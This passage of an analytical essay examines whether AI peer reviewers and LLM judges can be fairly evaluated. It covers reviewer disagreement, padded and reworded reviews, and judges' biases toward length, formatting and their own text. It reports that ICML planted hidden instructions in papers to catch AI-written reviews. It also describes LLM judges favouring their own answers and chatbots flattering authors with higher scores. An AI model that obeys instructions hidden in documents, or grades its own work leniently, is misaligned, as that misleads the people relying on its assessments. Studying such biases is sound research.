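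Much of the disagreement was about papers near the threshold. Area chairs could mark a decision as one that could go up or down a level, and counting those borderline disagreements as agreement lowers the disagreement rate to 16.0%. But the committees were no better at agreeing on the very best papers. One committee chose 29 papers for talks or other special attention and the other chose 25, with only 3 papers on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues note that these choices also depend on how widely a paper will appeal, and judgments of appeal may depend more on taste than scores do.

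Nobody has repeated the experiment since 2021, but Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, estimated the same disagreement rate from public scores at ICLR, another large machine learning conference. Huang's statistical model separates each paper's quality from reviewer noise, then simulates two committees reviewing the paper. For 2017 to 2025, the simulated committees disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers, with no robust trend even though submissions grew about 24-fold. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because the model gave 21.9% disagreement when Huang tested it with four reviewers per committee, compared with 26.6% in the NeurIPS experiment. One reason for the gap is that the public scores date from after the reviewers' discussions, so the model counts some of the reviewers' influence on one another as agreement about quality.

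### Noise, or different experts seeing different problems?

Low agreement between reviewers looks like measurement error. If two thermometers in the same room show 15 and 25 degrees, at least one is broken. On this view, a reviewer's verdict depends too much on mood, strictness and luck, and the remedy is to average more reviews or train reviewers better.

Other researchers see disagreement as a sign that editors chose the reviewers well. Bornmann and colleagues cite Bailar, who regards too much agreement as evidence that some reviewers are redundant, and Langfeldt, who argues that a panel with low agreement may be highly competent because it represents many views of what good research is. For example, an editor might ask both a statistician and a cardiologist to review a drug trial in order to get different comments from each.

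This second reading allows for a lot of disagreement even when every criticism is correct. Suppose each paper has ten real problems, one of them fatal, and each reviewer notices three at random and recommends rejection only after noticing the fatal one. Two reviewers will share, on average, less than one criticism (3 × 3 / 10 = 0.9) and give opposite verdicts on 42% of the papers. That is the rate expected by chance, so their kappa is 0. Averaging their verdicts would be a mistake, because the editor should act on the fatal flaw even if only one reviewer noticed it. With three reviewers, at least one notices it 66% of the time.

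Agreement statistics can't show whether reviewers noticed different problems or their disagreement is noise, but other evidence can. The most direct test is to check each criticism against the paper. If two reviewers raise different points and both sets hold up, they noticed different problems; if the points are false or trivial, the difference is noise. Bornmann and colleagues found very few studies that had compared the content of reviewers' comments to explain why they disagreed. Another test is to show reviewers what the others wrote, since a reviewer who missed a problem should change their mind. A third is to have the same person review the same paper again after some months, so that a difference in expertise can't explain any change of verdict.

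The 2021 experiment offers a rough version of the second test. After the decisions, Beygelzimer and colleagues showed senior committee members the other committee's reviews of the 203 papers on which the two committees had disagreed, and got responses about 99 of them. In 48% of responses, they said the paper was borderline and the committees had not really disagreed. In 45%, they stood by their own committee's decision, and in only 7% they thought the other committee had been right. Some described cases where one committee had found a serious issue that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work. But the organisers, who accepted any paper that one committee wanted unless the other had found a fatal flaw, rejected only four papers on those grounds. People are reluctant to admit mistakes, so the 7% is probably too low, but it would be surprising if most of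 the disagreements came from one committee overlooking something decisive.

Discussion did not bring the committees much closer either. The correlation between their average scores was 0.575 when authors first saw the reviews and 0.586 at the end. Huang cites work on ICLR in which disagreement among a paper's own reviewers fell by 9% to 10% after the authors replied. These results come from different conferences, but they suggest that reviewers move towards others in their group more than towards what a separate group would conclude.

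Some disagreement is also about values. In a survey at the same conference, co-authors ranked the papers they had written together and disagreed about a third of the time on which was better. Co-authors know their papers well, so missed problems are an unlikely explanation. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) attributed half of the variation in reviewers' quality scores in the 2014 experiment to subjective opinion. If part of that opinion is each reviewer's own standard, having the same people read every submission should make ratings more reliable, and it seems to. Bornmann and colleagues describe a trial for grant applications in which a few experts read every proposal in their subfield. With about four readers per proposal, the reliability of their ratings of the applicants was 0.88, equivalent to about 0.63 for a single reader.

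I think both accounts are partly right but apply to different things. Disagreement about verdicts comes mostly from noise and taste, and is concentrated near the acceptance threshold. When reviewers' lists of comments differ, it is more often because the reviewers noticed different things, since scientists who check individual criticisms find most of them correct.

### What matching human reviewers proves

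Agreement with humans is therefore a weak test of an AI critic. In the 2021 experiment, a program that rejected every paper without reading it would have matched a committee's decision 77.3% of the time on average, slightly more often than the two human committees matched each other (77.0%). The program's kappa would be zero, however, because kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance.

Scores have a similar problem. The correlation of 0.575 between the two committees' average scores, with about four reviewers each, implies a reliability of about 0.26 for a single reviewer. Even a critic that perfectly predicted the average score a paper would get from many reviewers would therefore correlate with any one reviewer at only √0.26, or about 0.51, and a critic that did no better than another reviewer would correlate at about 0.26.

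*Review Arcade* (2026) tested how well AI reviews align with human ones. The best model's scores were off by 0.65 points on average, only slightly better than the 0.68 from giving every paper the same score. One model reached a correlation of 0.281, slightly above the figure for human reviewers. That model was as good as a human by this measure, but the human figure is low, and a model could match it by responding to surface features that reviewers also like.

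Comparing comments is better in principle than comparing scores, because a comment can be right or wrong. But the usual method is to count how many of the human reviewers' points the AI also made. An AI reviewer therefore gets no credit for finding an error that the human reviewers missed, but does get credit for repeating their mistakes. AI and human reviewers' points overlap only partly, but if each human reviewer notices only some of a paper's problems, even an excellent critic will often fail to match a particular reviewer.

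*CoCoReviewBench*, a set of 3,900 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, tries to make human reviews a more reliable standard for testing AI reviewers. It skips a category of criticism when no human reviewer of the paper covered it, and uses the discussions between reviewers, authors and area chairs to filter out unreliable reviews. This should reduce the penalty for AI reviewers that find real problems the human reviewers missed, but the standard still consists of problems that people noticed.

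### Finding superficial reviews

A reviewer can also agree with the other reviewers without having read the paper carefully. Researchers have mainly tried to detect this by labelling bad arguments, rating whole reviews, and counting what reviews mention.

The first approach grew out of guidelines for ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for the main natural language processing conferences. The guidelines list "lazy" reasons for criticising a paper, such as that its results are unsurprising or its method is too simple. *LazyReview* (Purkayastha, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines lazy thinking as dismissing or criticising a paper based on superficial rules of thumb or preconceptions instead of thorough analysis. One of its examples is a reviewer who doubts a method because the authors tested it only on German.

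GPT-4 extracted 1,776 passages that might show lazy thinking, each one to five sentences long, from 684 reviews from 2022. Two doctoral students then assigned the passages to categories, and a more senior researcher settled disagreements. The final scheme has 16 kinds of lazy thinking, plus "none" and "not enough information". With the original guidelines, the students' agreement (kappa) was only 0.31. Longer descriptions and new categories raised it to 0.38, and adding a worked example for each category raised it to 0.52. A new pair of annotators reached 0.32, 0.36 and 0.48 at the same stages, so the improvement wasn't just the first pair getting used to each other.

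The most common kind among the 500 passages the students labelled was a demand for extra experiments without a good reason. Complaints about novelty and about language errors came next. Most passages were one sentence long.

The annotators who assigned these labels saw the review but not the paper. They could tell that a reviewer had called a result "not novel" without citing earlier work, but not whether the reviewer was right. Nor could they tell whether a request for another experiment was a reflex or identified the one control that the conclusions depend on. The labels therefore capture missing support better than missing depth. The share of passages labeled lazy also doesn't show how common lazy reviewing is, because GPT-4 had picked passages that looked suspicious. A better clue is that lazy reasoning made up 24.3% of the problems that authors reported with their reviews at a 2023 conference,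 although authors whose papers were rejected aren't neutral.

Purkayastha and colleagues also trained small open models to find lazy passages. On the last batch of test passages, the best model separated lazy from acceptable ones with 91% accuracy, compared with 52% for always choosing the more common label. Identifying the exact kind of laziness was harder, with a best result of 59%. Most models did better when given only the passage than when also given the rest of the review. Long inputs may have hurt these small models' performance, but the difference also suggests that they were responding to wording.

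The labels seem to help reviewers. Four doctoral students, all with access to the papers, rewrote 50 reviews in two groups of two. Both groups had the guidelines, but only one saw which passages had been labelled lazy. Judges preferred that group's versions to the other group's in 70% of comparisons for constructiveness and 70% for justification. Reviewers without the labels often just moved a complaint from the "weaknesses" section to the "comments" section. Because each group had only two writers, the result may partly reflect who was in which group.

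### Rating and counting at scale

*RottenReviews* (Ebrahimi, Sadeghian and colleagues, 2025) collected about 55,000 reviews of roughly 15,000 papers from two conferences and two journals. It computed simple features of each review, and some of the averages roughly indicate how much detail a typical human reviewer provides.

| Average per review | NeurIPS 2024 | ICLR 2024 | F1000Research | Semantic Web Journal |
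|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 439 | 425 | 398 | 782 |
| References to other work | 1.3 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| Comments on a specific part of the paper | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 7.3 |
| Questions | 3.8 | 4.0 | 1.7 | 2.9 |

At three of the four venues, the average reviewer pointed to a particular section, figure or equation fewer than twice, which is not much for a paper that may run to dozens of pages. Reviewers for the Semantic Web Journal wrote nearly twice as much and pointed to specific places about four times as often. These counts are an imperfect measure of depth, since a vague review can still mention a figure and a deep one can discuss an argument without giving a section number.

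To find out which features are associated with quality, Ebrahimi and colleagues had 18 annotators rate 753 of the reviews on 13 dimensions, including comprehensiveness, factuality, fairness and how easily authors could act on the comments, and give each an overall score out of 100. The annotators were graduate students rating reviews of papers in their own areas, but they saw only each paper's title and abstract, so their factuality ratings are hard to interpret.

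Length predicted the overall score better than any other feature, with a Kendall's tau of 0.51. Tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so, ignoring ties, the longer of two reviews got the higher score about three times out of four. Simple statistical models that combined the features reached more than 0.45 on reviews not used to fit them, while GPT-4o, the best of three LLM judges, reached about 0.38. Ebrahimi and colleagues treat this gap as a weakness of LLM judges. It could also be a weakness of the ratings, since people who haven't read the paper can judge a review by little except how thorough it looks, and a model trained on their scores will learn to do the same.

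The largest dataset contains 1.3 million reports that reviewers sent to 740 Elsevier journals between 2018 and 2020. In *Measuring the developmental function of peer review*, Garcia-Costa, Squazzoni and colleagues (2022) used it to try to measure how far these reports help authors improve their papers. They adapted the ARCADIA checklist into ten topics, such as methods, statistics, limitations and data availability, and built a dictionary of 1,565 terms that signal them. For each topic, they counted the matching terms in a report and ranked that count between 0 and 1 relative to other reports that mention the topic. A report with no matching terms got 0. Its overall score is the average of the ten values.

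Reports for social science and economics journals scored highest, by about 10%, and their reviewers took longest, with a median of 24 days compared with 15 to 19 in other fields. Within a field, reports that took longer also scored higher, but outside the social sciences, those that took ten more days scored only about 3% higher. Reports by junior reviewers scored about 8% higher than those by senior reviewers. In the physical sciences, reviewers wrote most about methods and writing and least about data availability and limitations.

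Like the RQI, this score records which topics a review covers, not whether the reviewer is right. A senior reviewer who makes the same points in half the words will also usually score lower. Garcia-Costa and colleagues say their ten topics are uncorrelated, but they report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.82, which implies an average correlation of about 0.31 between topics. Length is a likely cause, since a longer report has more room for words of every kind. In *Relationship between journal impact factor and the thoroughness and helpfulness*, a study of 10,000 biomedical reviews, Severin, Strinzel and colleagues (2023) had two researchers label sentences by hand. Sentence labels make it possible to compare the share of a review spent on each topic instead of the number of words.

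There is good evidence that human reviews are often short and unspecific, but no large dataset shows how often they correctly address the points on which a paper's conclusions depend.

### How many "human" reviews are written by AI?

Recent human reviews are also a flawed baseline because AI wrote many of them. Pangram, which makes software for detecting AI text, analyzed the reviews for ICLR 2026 and classified 15,899 of them, or 21%, as fully AI-generated. It found some AI involvement in over half. Many news outlets reported the figure, including Semafor in *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* (2026). Earlier estimates were lower. Huang cites work by Liang and colleagues estimating that AI substantially modified 6.5% to 16.9% of review text across four conferences in 2023 and 2024, and 10.6% at ICLR 2024. The two measures differ, so the numbers don't give an exact growth rate.

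Pangram has a commercial interest in the result and was testing with its own product. It ran a sensible check on ICLR reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT was in wide use, and reports that the detector never confused fully human text with fully AI-generated text. But that check provides little evidence about AI text that the detector misses, or about people whose own writing has since picked up habits from chatbots. Detectors also can't measure the work a reviewer did before the text was written. A review by someone who spent a day on the paper and asked a model to turn rough notes into prose may look the same as one by someone who uploaded the PDF and pasted the answer. A small error rate also matters more for individuals than for the total. If 1% of 60,000 human reviews were misclassified as AI-generated, the 21% figure would hardly change, but 600 reviews would draw false accusations.

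ICLR allowed reviewers to use AI if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the content. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) banned AI use in 2026 and hid instructions in the papers that told AI models to include telltale phrases in their reviews. Authors also had to serve as reviewers, and Semafor reports that this method caught about 2% of them and that the organisers rejected their papers. The method gives stronger evidence about each case than a detector does, but it misses anyone who noticed the hidden text or deleted the phrases. The 2% is therefore a minimum, and it comes from a conference with a ban, so it doesn't contradict the 21%.

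Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that the AI-generated reviews at ICLR were also significantly longer and gave papers an average score of 4.4, compared with 4.1 for fully human reviews. Pangram attributes the higher scores to chatbots' tendency to flatter, though reviewers who have a chatbot write their reviews may also be more lenient to begin with. Either way, a researcher who compares a new AI critic with "human" reviews from 2026 is partly comparing AI with AI. The reviews behind LazyReview and the Elsevier study are old enough to avoid this problem, but half of the venues in RottenReviews are conferences from 2024, when AI-generated reviews were already appearing among the human ones.

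## Do ratings of reviews follow substance, or length and polish?

The strong link between length and scores in RottenReviews doesn't prove that raters reward length itself, since a reviewer who finds more problems needs more words to describe them. To separate length and polish from substance, a researcher has to lengthen a review without improving it, or reword it without changing its content, and see whether the scores change. One team has tested human raters with lengthened reviews, and another has tested LLM judges with reworded ones.

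### Padding ten reviews

Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, collected 24,638 evaluations of 9,870 reviews at the NeurIPS 2022 conference. The 7,740 evaluators were volunteers. Authors rated the reviews of their own submissions, and reviewers rated other people's reviews of a paper they had also reviewed. Meta-reviewers, who oversee the reviewing of a batch of papers, rated reviews from their batch. External evaluators had relevant expertise but no previous involvement with the paper. All evaluators received the paper along with the review.

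Evaluators scored each review's overall quality from 1 to 7. A 1 is for a generic review that would fit any paper, a 4 for an acceptable one in which nothing stands out, and a 7 for one that helps the authors improve the paper substantially or gives information crucial to the decision. Evaluators also rated, from −2 to 2, how far they agreed with four statements: that the review shows an adequate understanding of the paper, covers all the required aspects, supports its evaluations well, and gives constructive feedback. Goldberg and colleagues based the questions partly on the RQI but went further by telling evaluators to consider, when rating support, whether the reviewer's factual arguments are correct.

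For the padding experiment, the researchers took one review of each of ten papers and wrote a longer version by hand. They copied in the paper's abstract, repeated the summary in other sections, added introductory sentences, and wrote out the reviewer's multiple-choice ratings as text. The average length rose from 268 to 755 words.

One of these reviews began with a three-sentence summary. The padded version opens with "Let me begin my review by providing some context", repeats the three sentences almost word for word, and then adds most of the abstract. One objection, which began "Training efficiency", now begins "The second con in my opinion is regarding the training efficiency". The reviewer's three objections and two questions are otherwise unchanged, and a new closing paragraph summarises the paper again.

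Each of 458 external evaluators then rated one review, in either its original or its padded version, chosen at random. They had not seen the reviews before and did not know that the experiment was about length. To compare the groups, Goldberg and colleagues paired every evaluation of a padded review with every evaluation of its original and calculated

τ = (pairs in which the padded version scored higher + half of the tied pairs) / all pairs

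A τ of 0.5 means that padding had no effect, and a τ of 1 would mean that the padded version always scored higher. (This is a different measure from Kendall's tau.)

| Question | Range | τ | Gain in mean score from padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 1 to 7 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Coverage | −2 to 2 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Constructiveness | −2 to 2 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Support | −2 to 2 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
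| Understanding | −2 to 2 | 0.57 | 0.25 |

The mean overall score rose from 3.73 to 4.29. The coverage score rose most, by about a fifth of its range. Part of that increase may be legitimate, because the guidance asks reviewers to comment on the paper's soundness, presentation and contribution, and the padding sometimes included the reviewer's ratings of these. But that can't explain why evaluators also rated the padded reviews as better supported and more constructive, since the padding contained no new evidence or suggestions.

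An increase of 0.56 points is large compared with the differences between reviews. Goldberg and colleagues used a model to split each score in the main dataset into the review's quality, the evaluator's general strictness and a remainder. The variance of quality was 0.581, so its standard deviation was about 0.76 points. Padding therefore raised scores by almost three-quarters of a standard deviation, enough to lift an average review above about 77% of the others. If anything, this comparison understates the effect of padding, because "quality" in this model is whatever evaluators agree on, including any shared taste for long reviews.

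The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The confidence interval for τ, 0.60 to 0.69, accounts for variation among evaluators but not for the choice of the ten reviews. The original reviews were also much shorter than the 439-word average at NeurIPS two years later, and padding may raise the ratings of longer reviews less. People who had reviewed the paper themselves might be less influenced by padding. Meta-reviewers rated the padded versions 0.39 points higher than the originals, compared with 0.58 points for reviewers, but the trial included only 124 meta-reviewers, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

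### What authors like, and how often evaluators disagree

Authors took no part in the padding experiment, but their ratings have a bigger problem because they favour reviews that recommend acceptance. To check whether those reviews were simply better, Goldberg and colleagues matched 418 pairs of ratings. In each pair, the same author had rated a favourable and an unfavourable review of the same paper. The longer review was at most 1.5 times the length of the shorter, and the reviews' average scores from non-authors were within a point of each other.

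Authors still rated the favourable review 1.41 points higher on the seven-point scale (τ = 0.82), two and a half times the effect of padding. They also rated the unfavourable reviewers more than a point lower on five-point scales for how well they understood the paper and how well they supported their points.

Authors may rate negative reviews lower because they notice mistakes that the other evaluators miss. The matching can't rule this out, because it relies on those evaluators' judgment. But mistakes would have to be much more common in negative reviews than in positive ones to produce a gap this large, and the other evaluators' ratings did not vary strongly with the reviewer's verdict. Independent experts could test this explanation directly by checking the claims that authors dispute.

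The bias matters for surveys that ask authors to compare AI and human reviews. If the AI reviewer is more lenient, authors may prefer it just for that. Goldberg and colleagues warn that this could have affected an early study by Liang and colleagues, in which authors compared GPT-4 feedback with human reviews. They add that longer AI reviews could also have made the result misleadingly good.

Evaluators often disagreed with one another too. Whenever two evaluators had rated the same two reviews, Goldberg and colleagues checked whether both ranked the reviews in the same order, leaving out ties. The evaluators disagreed 28% to 32% of the time, depending on the question, compared with 50% for random scores. Reviewers rating papers at NeurIPS 2016 disagreed at a similar rate, 25% to 30%. Leaving out ties makes agreement look higher than it was. On the overall score, 29% of comparisons were ties,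 so two evaluators picked the same review as the better one only about half the time.

The fitted model supports the same conclusion. Differences between reviews account for about 34% of the variance in scores from anyone other than an author, which happens to equal the mean intraclass correlation that Bornmann and colleagues found for reviewers' ratings of papers. A conference could get steadier scores by averaging those of several evaluators, but this would not remove a preference for length that most of them share.

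### The same review in other words

An LLM judge has no paper at stake, but it may still reward polish. Amirshahi, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging a Review by its Cover*, using rewritten reviews from a dataset that Sadeghian, Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues (2026) describe in *PeerPrism*. Sadeghian's team gave six language models 674 human reviews of ICLR and NeurIPS papers and told each model to restyle every review without adding information, which produced 4,044 rewrites. The models saw only the review, not the paper.

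GPT-5-mini then scored originals and rewrites on 29 metrics from four existing evaluation schemes. ReviewEval rates analytical depth and counts insights. REMOR detects components such as criticism, examples and suggested solutions. RottenReviews gives broad ratings of qualities such as fairness and comprehensiveness, and ScholarPeer compares a review with a human-written one. Amirshahi and colleagues left out three metrics that explicitly concern style or presentation, because rewriting should change those.

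They ran two statistical tests on each metric, both based on the difference *d* between the rewrite's score and the original's. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test checks for a shift in scores. It ranks the differences by absolute size, then compares the total rank of the rises with that of the falls. If the totals differ by more than chance would explain, the metric is sensitive to wording.

When this test finds nothing, there may still be a shift that the data are too few or too noisy to detect. An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first chooses a margin, a shift too small to matter in practice, and then tests whether the data rule out an average shift as large as the margin in either direction. Only a metric that passes counts as robust. Amirshahi and colleagues set the margin at

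margin = 0.2 × standard deviation of *d*

A metric can pass both tests or neither. Suppose the differences on a 100-point metric have a standard deviation of 10, so the margin is 2 points. With 4,000 independent pairs, an average shift of 1 point would be easy to detect and clearly within the margin, so the metric would be both sensitive and robust. With 20 pairs, the same shift would leave both tests inconclusive.

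Of the 29 metrics, 23 shifted detectably and failed the equivalence test, while the other 6 passed it and showed no detectable shift. The table gives seven examples.

| Metric | Range | Average shift | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RottenReviews: overall score | 0 to 100 | +5.57 | 0.62 | Sensitive |
| RottenReviews: comprehensiveness | 0 to 5 | +0.383 | 0.061 | Sensitive |
| RottenReviews: relevance | 0 to 5 | +0.012 | 0.012 | Sensitive |
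| ScholarPeer: analytical depth | 1 to 10 | −1.19 | 0.16 | Sensitive |
| REMOR: examples | 0 to 1 | +0.018 | 0.022 | Sensitive |
| REMOR: criticism | 0 to 1 | +0.017 | 0.033 | Robust |
| ReviewEval: total insights | Count | −0.36 | 0.92 | Robust |

The other robust metrics were ReviewEval's count of actionable insights and its actionability score, and REMOR's measures of comments on methods and on results. Amirshahi and colleagues point out that the robust metrics concern fairly concrete things a judge can locate in the text, whereas scores for broad impressions such as depth, fairness and overall quality shifted.

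This pattern is plausible, but the list of six is unstable. When Amirshahi and colleagues repeated the analysis with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, 24 of the 29 classifications stayed the same, but three of the five that changed were REMOR's robust metrics. Only ReviewEval's three were robust with both judges. A robust metric can also be a poor one, since a count of insights may be unaffected by wording and still rise when a reviewer lists trivial points.

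### Why some scores rose and others fell

Most scores from ReviewEval, REMOR and RottenReviews rose after rewriting, probably because the judge treated fluency and clearer organisation as signs of a better review. ScholarPeer's scores fell. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that this is because ScholarPeer compares each review with a human-written reference, and reviews rewritten by a model resemble that reference less.

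The same judge scored the same rewrites 0.31 points out of 5 higher than the originals on RottenReviews' constructiveness measure, but 0.71 points out of 10 lower on ScholarPeer's "constructive value". The rewrites can't have been both more and less constructive than the originals. Rewriting may improve a review, since authors can act more easily on a clear, polite objection than on a garbled or rude one. Goldberg and colleagues' guidance also includes politeness in constructiveness, so some increase in that score might be deserved. But most of the depth scores rose as well, and a clearer style doesn't deepen an analysis.

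Changes in content during rewriting can't explain the large score shifts, although they could explain small ones such as those for relevance and examples. Three graduate students checked 50 pairs, with two of them judging each pair, and 94% of their answers were that both versions would give an author essentially the same feedback. If 6% of all the rewrites changed the feedback, and only these moved the scores, they would have had to gain an average of about 93 points out of 100 to produce the average rise of 5.57 in the RottenReviews overall score.

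The small shifts are also doubtful because the tests treat the pairs as independent, although six rewrites share each original and several originals concern the same paper. In the worst case, all six rewrites of a review always shift together, and the effective sample is a sixth of its apparent size. The p-value for REMOR's examples metric would then rise from 0.00003 to roughly 0.09. The smaller sample would make no practical difference for comprehensiveness, where the p-value has 123 zeros after the decimal point.

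The equivalence margin is the weakest part of the design because it depends on how much each metric's scores vary. The criticism and examples metrics shifted by almost the same amount on the same scale, but only criticism passed, because its scores varied more from pair to pair, which widened its margin. Relevance failed with a shift of 0.012 on a five-point scale, too small to matter to an editor, while the count of insights could have shifted by almost one per review and stayed within its margin. The test was also stricter for RottenReviews' metrics than for most, because their scores are averaged over all of a paper's reviews, which reduces the spread. It would be better to set the margin in advance as the smallest shift that would change a decision, for example by reversing the order of two typical reviews.

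Most of the broad ratings would have failed even with a wider margin. The count of 23 also depends on the significance threshold, which Amirshahi and colleagues lowered from the usual 0.05 to 0.0017 because they were testing 29 metrics. At 0.05, at least 26 metrics would have shown a detectable shift, and some of those would have been both sensitive and robust, so the sizes of the shifts are more informative than the count.

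### When longer reviews really are better

Goldberg and colleagues accept that a long review may come from a careful reading. They cite a study of a 2012 computer vision conference, where authors found longer reviews slightly more helpful, and work by Maddi and Miotti, who found that published articles with longer reviews later received more citations. Neither result separates length from content, and an ambitious paper might attract both long reviews and many citations. They also cite an experiment by Callaham and colleagues that gives stronger evidence that ratings partly follow substance. Reviewers assessed a fictitious manuscript with known flaws, and editors' ratings of the reviews correlated somewhat with the number of flaws reported.

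Some LLM judges also respond to both substance and length. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) had five models compare pairs of chatbot answers. In 50 pairs, one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the longer answer much more often than the shorter one, GPT-4o was about neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter. In another 25 pairs, the shorter answer was incomplete, and every judge picked the complete one at least 88% of the time. A judge can therefore recognise missing content and still give credit for filler. These are older models, but the same design would work well for reviews if researchers padded some and deleted genuine criticisms from others.

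Formatting affected Soumik's judges more than length did. Four of the five strongly preferred answers formatted in Markdown, a simple markup for headings and lists, to plain prose with the same content. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. Correcting for length alone would not remove this preference.

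Length still needs attention because AI reviews tend to be long. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), which compared twelve models, the AI reviews were two to three times as long as human ones and had a less varied vocabulary. A common correction is to include the difference in length in a statistical model of which text a judge prefers, and then remove its effect. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes how Dubois and colleagues used this method to bring a model's verdicts on chatbots closer to a public ranking. It also describes later work suggesting that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. If so, the correction removes credit for substance as well as for padding, because it treats words that describe another flaw the same as words that repeat the abstract.

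*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the form of the correction matters. In the study, GPT-5 rated reviews of 50 ICLR papers using Goldberg and colleagues' questions almost word for word, plus one on conciseness. GPT-5's own reviews averaged 3,447 words and scored 6.7 out of 7, while human reviews averaged 454 words and scored 3.5.

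The padding experiment gives a causal estimate of how much extra words raise scores, at least from human raters. If every doubling of length adds the same amount, the estimate is about 0.37 points per doubling, and length would explain roughly 1.1 of the 3.2 points between GPT-5 and the humans. If every extra word adds the same amount, length would explain 3.4 points, more than the whole gap. The longest padded reviews had about 850 words, so the experiment doesn't show which assumption is closer to the truth at 3,000 words. But length clearly wasn't all that mattered to the judge, since reviews by Llama 4 Scout were four times as long as the human ones and also scored 3.5.

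Another approach is to compare equal numbers of criticisms. Fichtl and colleagues measured the share of human reviewers' criticisms of a paper that also appeared in another review. On the ICLR papers, GPT-5's reviews covered 52% of them, while an individual human reviewer covered 27% of the other human reviewers' criticisms. But across both venues in the study, GPT-5 made a median of 36 criticisms per review and the humans 11. Fichtl and colleagues therefore limited each review to the average number of criticisms per human reviewer of that paper, and averaged the coverage over every possible selection of that size. This removed most of GPT-5's advantage.

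This removes the reward for quantity, but it also ignores the order of the criticisms. A review that opens with five decisive objections and adds 31 minor ones gets the same score as one that puts the five at the end. An author who plans to work through all 36 may care more about the uncorrected figure, while an editor with ten minutes needs to know how useful the first few are.

### Judges that prefer their own text

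Fichtl and colleagues acknowledge that their judge, GPT-5, may also have been biased towards its own reviews. It gave them the maximum score for understanding, coverage, support and constructiveness on almost every ICLR paper. High scores alone don't show bias, since the reviews may be good, so researchers need to compare the judge's scores with another evaluator's scores for the same reviews.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, did this with medical answers. Eight models each answered 620 questions from physicians, and then each model ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing who wrote them. The measure of self-preference is

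bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the answer's own model

All eight models favoured themselves, by 1.22 places on average. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for a Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Removing the scoring criteria made almost no difference.

Other measures from the same experiment gave different results. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did, but when it scored answers from 0 to 5, it gave its own 0.75 points less than they did. The scores alone would suggest that Terra was biased against its own answers, but it may just score all answers strictly, which would lower its scores without affecting its rankings.

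A more charitable reading of these rankings is that a model writes what it considers a good answer and then applies the same standard as a judge. The other models are not necessarily right where they disagree. Ansari and colleagues had not completed their comparison with physicians' ratings. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoided the problem by using criteria that a computer can check, such as whether a program passes a given test. Using only criteria that an answer had failed, they compared how often a judge wrongly passed its own answers with how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models.

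On programming tasks, eight of twelve judges were significantly more lenient towards their own answers. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to overlook its own failures, but both error rates behind this ratio were small, since its verdicts were 97% accurate overall. On a benchmark of simple instructions, such as avoiding commas, only two judges showed a significant bias. The bias was much stronger when judges compared two answers than when they checked one answer against a list of criteria, which is a reason to prefer checklists when an LLM judge compares AI and human reviews.

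*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) covers 20 models. Eight favoured their own text, nine marked it down, and three did neither to a measurable extent. Researchers therefore can't assume which way an untested judge is biased, or correct for the bias by deducting the same amount from every judge's ratings of its own text.

Style probably causes much of the self-preference. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge selections from a shared list of story constraints, which left no writing style to recognise. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made each selection, but returned when a label attributed the selection to the judge, even if the label was false. In Ansari and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, showing the models' names slightly reduced the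 bias. A model may not recognise its own version name, which would make the name a weaker cue than an explicit label. Hiding the names did little to prevent the bias when the text still had its original style.

Some of the higher scores for rewritten reviews may reflect the judges' preference for familiar text rather than for polish in general. Gemini 2.5 Flash was both the second judge and one of the six models that rewrote the reviews. Two of the others, GPT-5 and o4-mini, come from the same company as the main judge, GPT-5-mini. The existing data could help separate the two explanations. If Gemini's scores exceed GPT-5-mini's by more on Gemini's own rewrites than on the other models' rewrites, the extra amount is self-preference.

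Panels of judges from different companies partly protect against self-preference. In Pombal and colleagues' tests, a majority vote of five models reduced it but did not eliminate it. A panel can't remove a preference that all its members share, such as one for AI text in general.

Another remedy is to calibrate the judge on expert ratings. *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected about 3,000 expert comparisons of literature reviews, which are surveys of existing research rather than peer reviews. The experts preferred human drafts to AI ones in 77% of the comparisons that produced a winner. Ordinary LLM judges' rankings of the systems had a correlation of only about 0.47 with the experts' ranking, but a judge calibrated on the experts' choices reached about 0.79. The same method could work for peer reviews, but a judge calibrated on ratings like those at NeurIPS would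 probably also learn to reward padding.

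## Do human and AI reviewers find errors known to be there?

Padding and rewording can raise a review's rating without improving its content, so researchers also need a test that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the review. One option is to take a paper, often one that has already passed peer review, and add known mistakes, such as a reversed conclusion or a missing explanation of how a trial assigned patients to treatments. The researchers then send the altered paper to reviewers and count how many of the mistakes each review reports.

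Deciding whether a comment describes a planted error still takes judgment, but people do it more consistently than they rate quality. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), pairs of raters counted the major errors found in BMJ reviews and scored the same reviews for quality. The intraclass correlation was 0.91 for the number of major errors found and 0.65 for the total RQI score.

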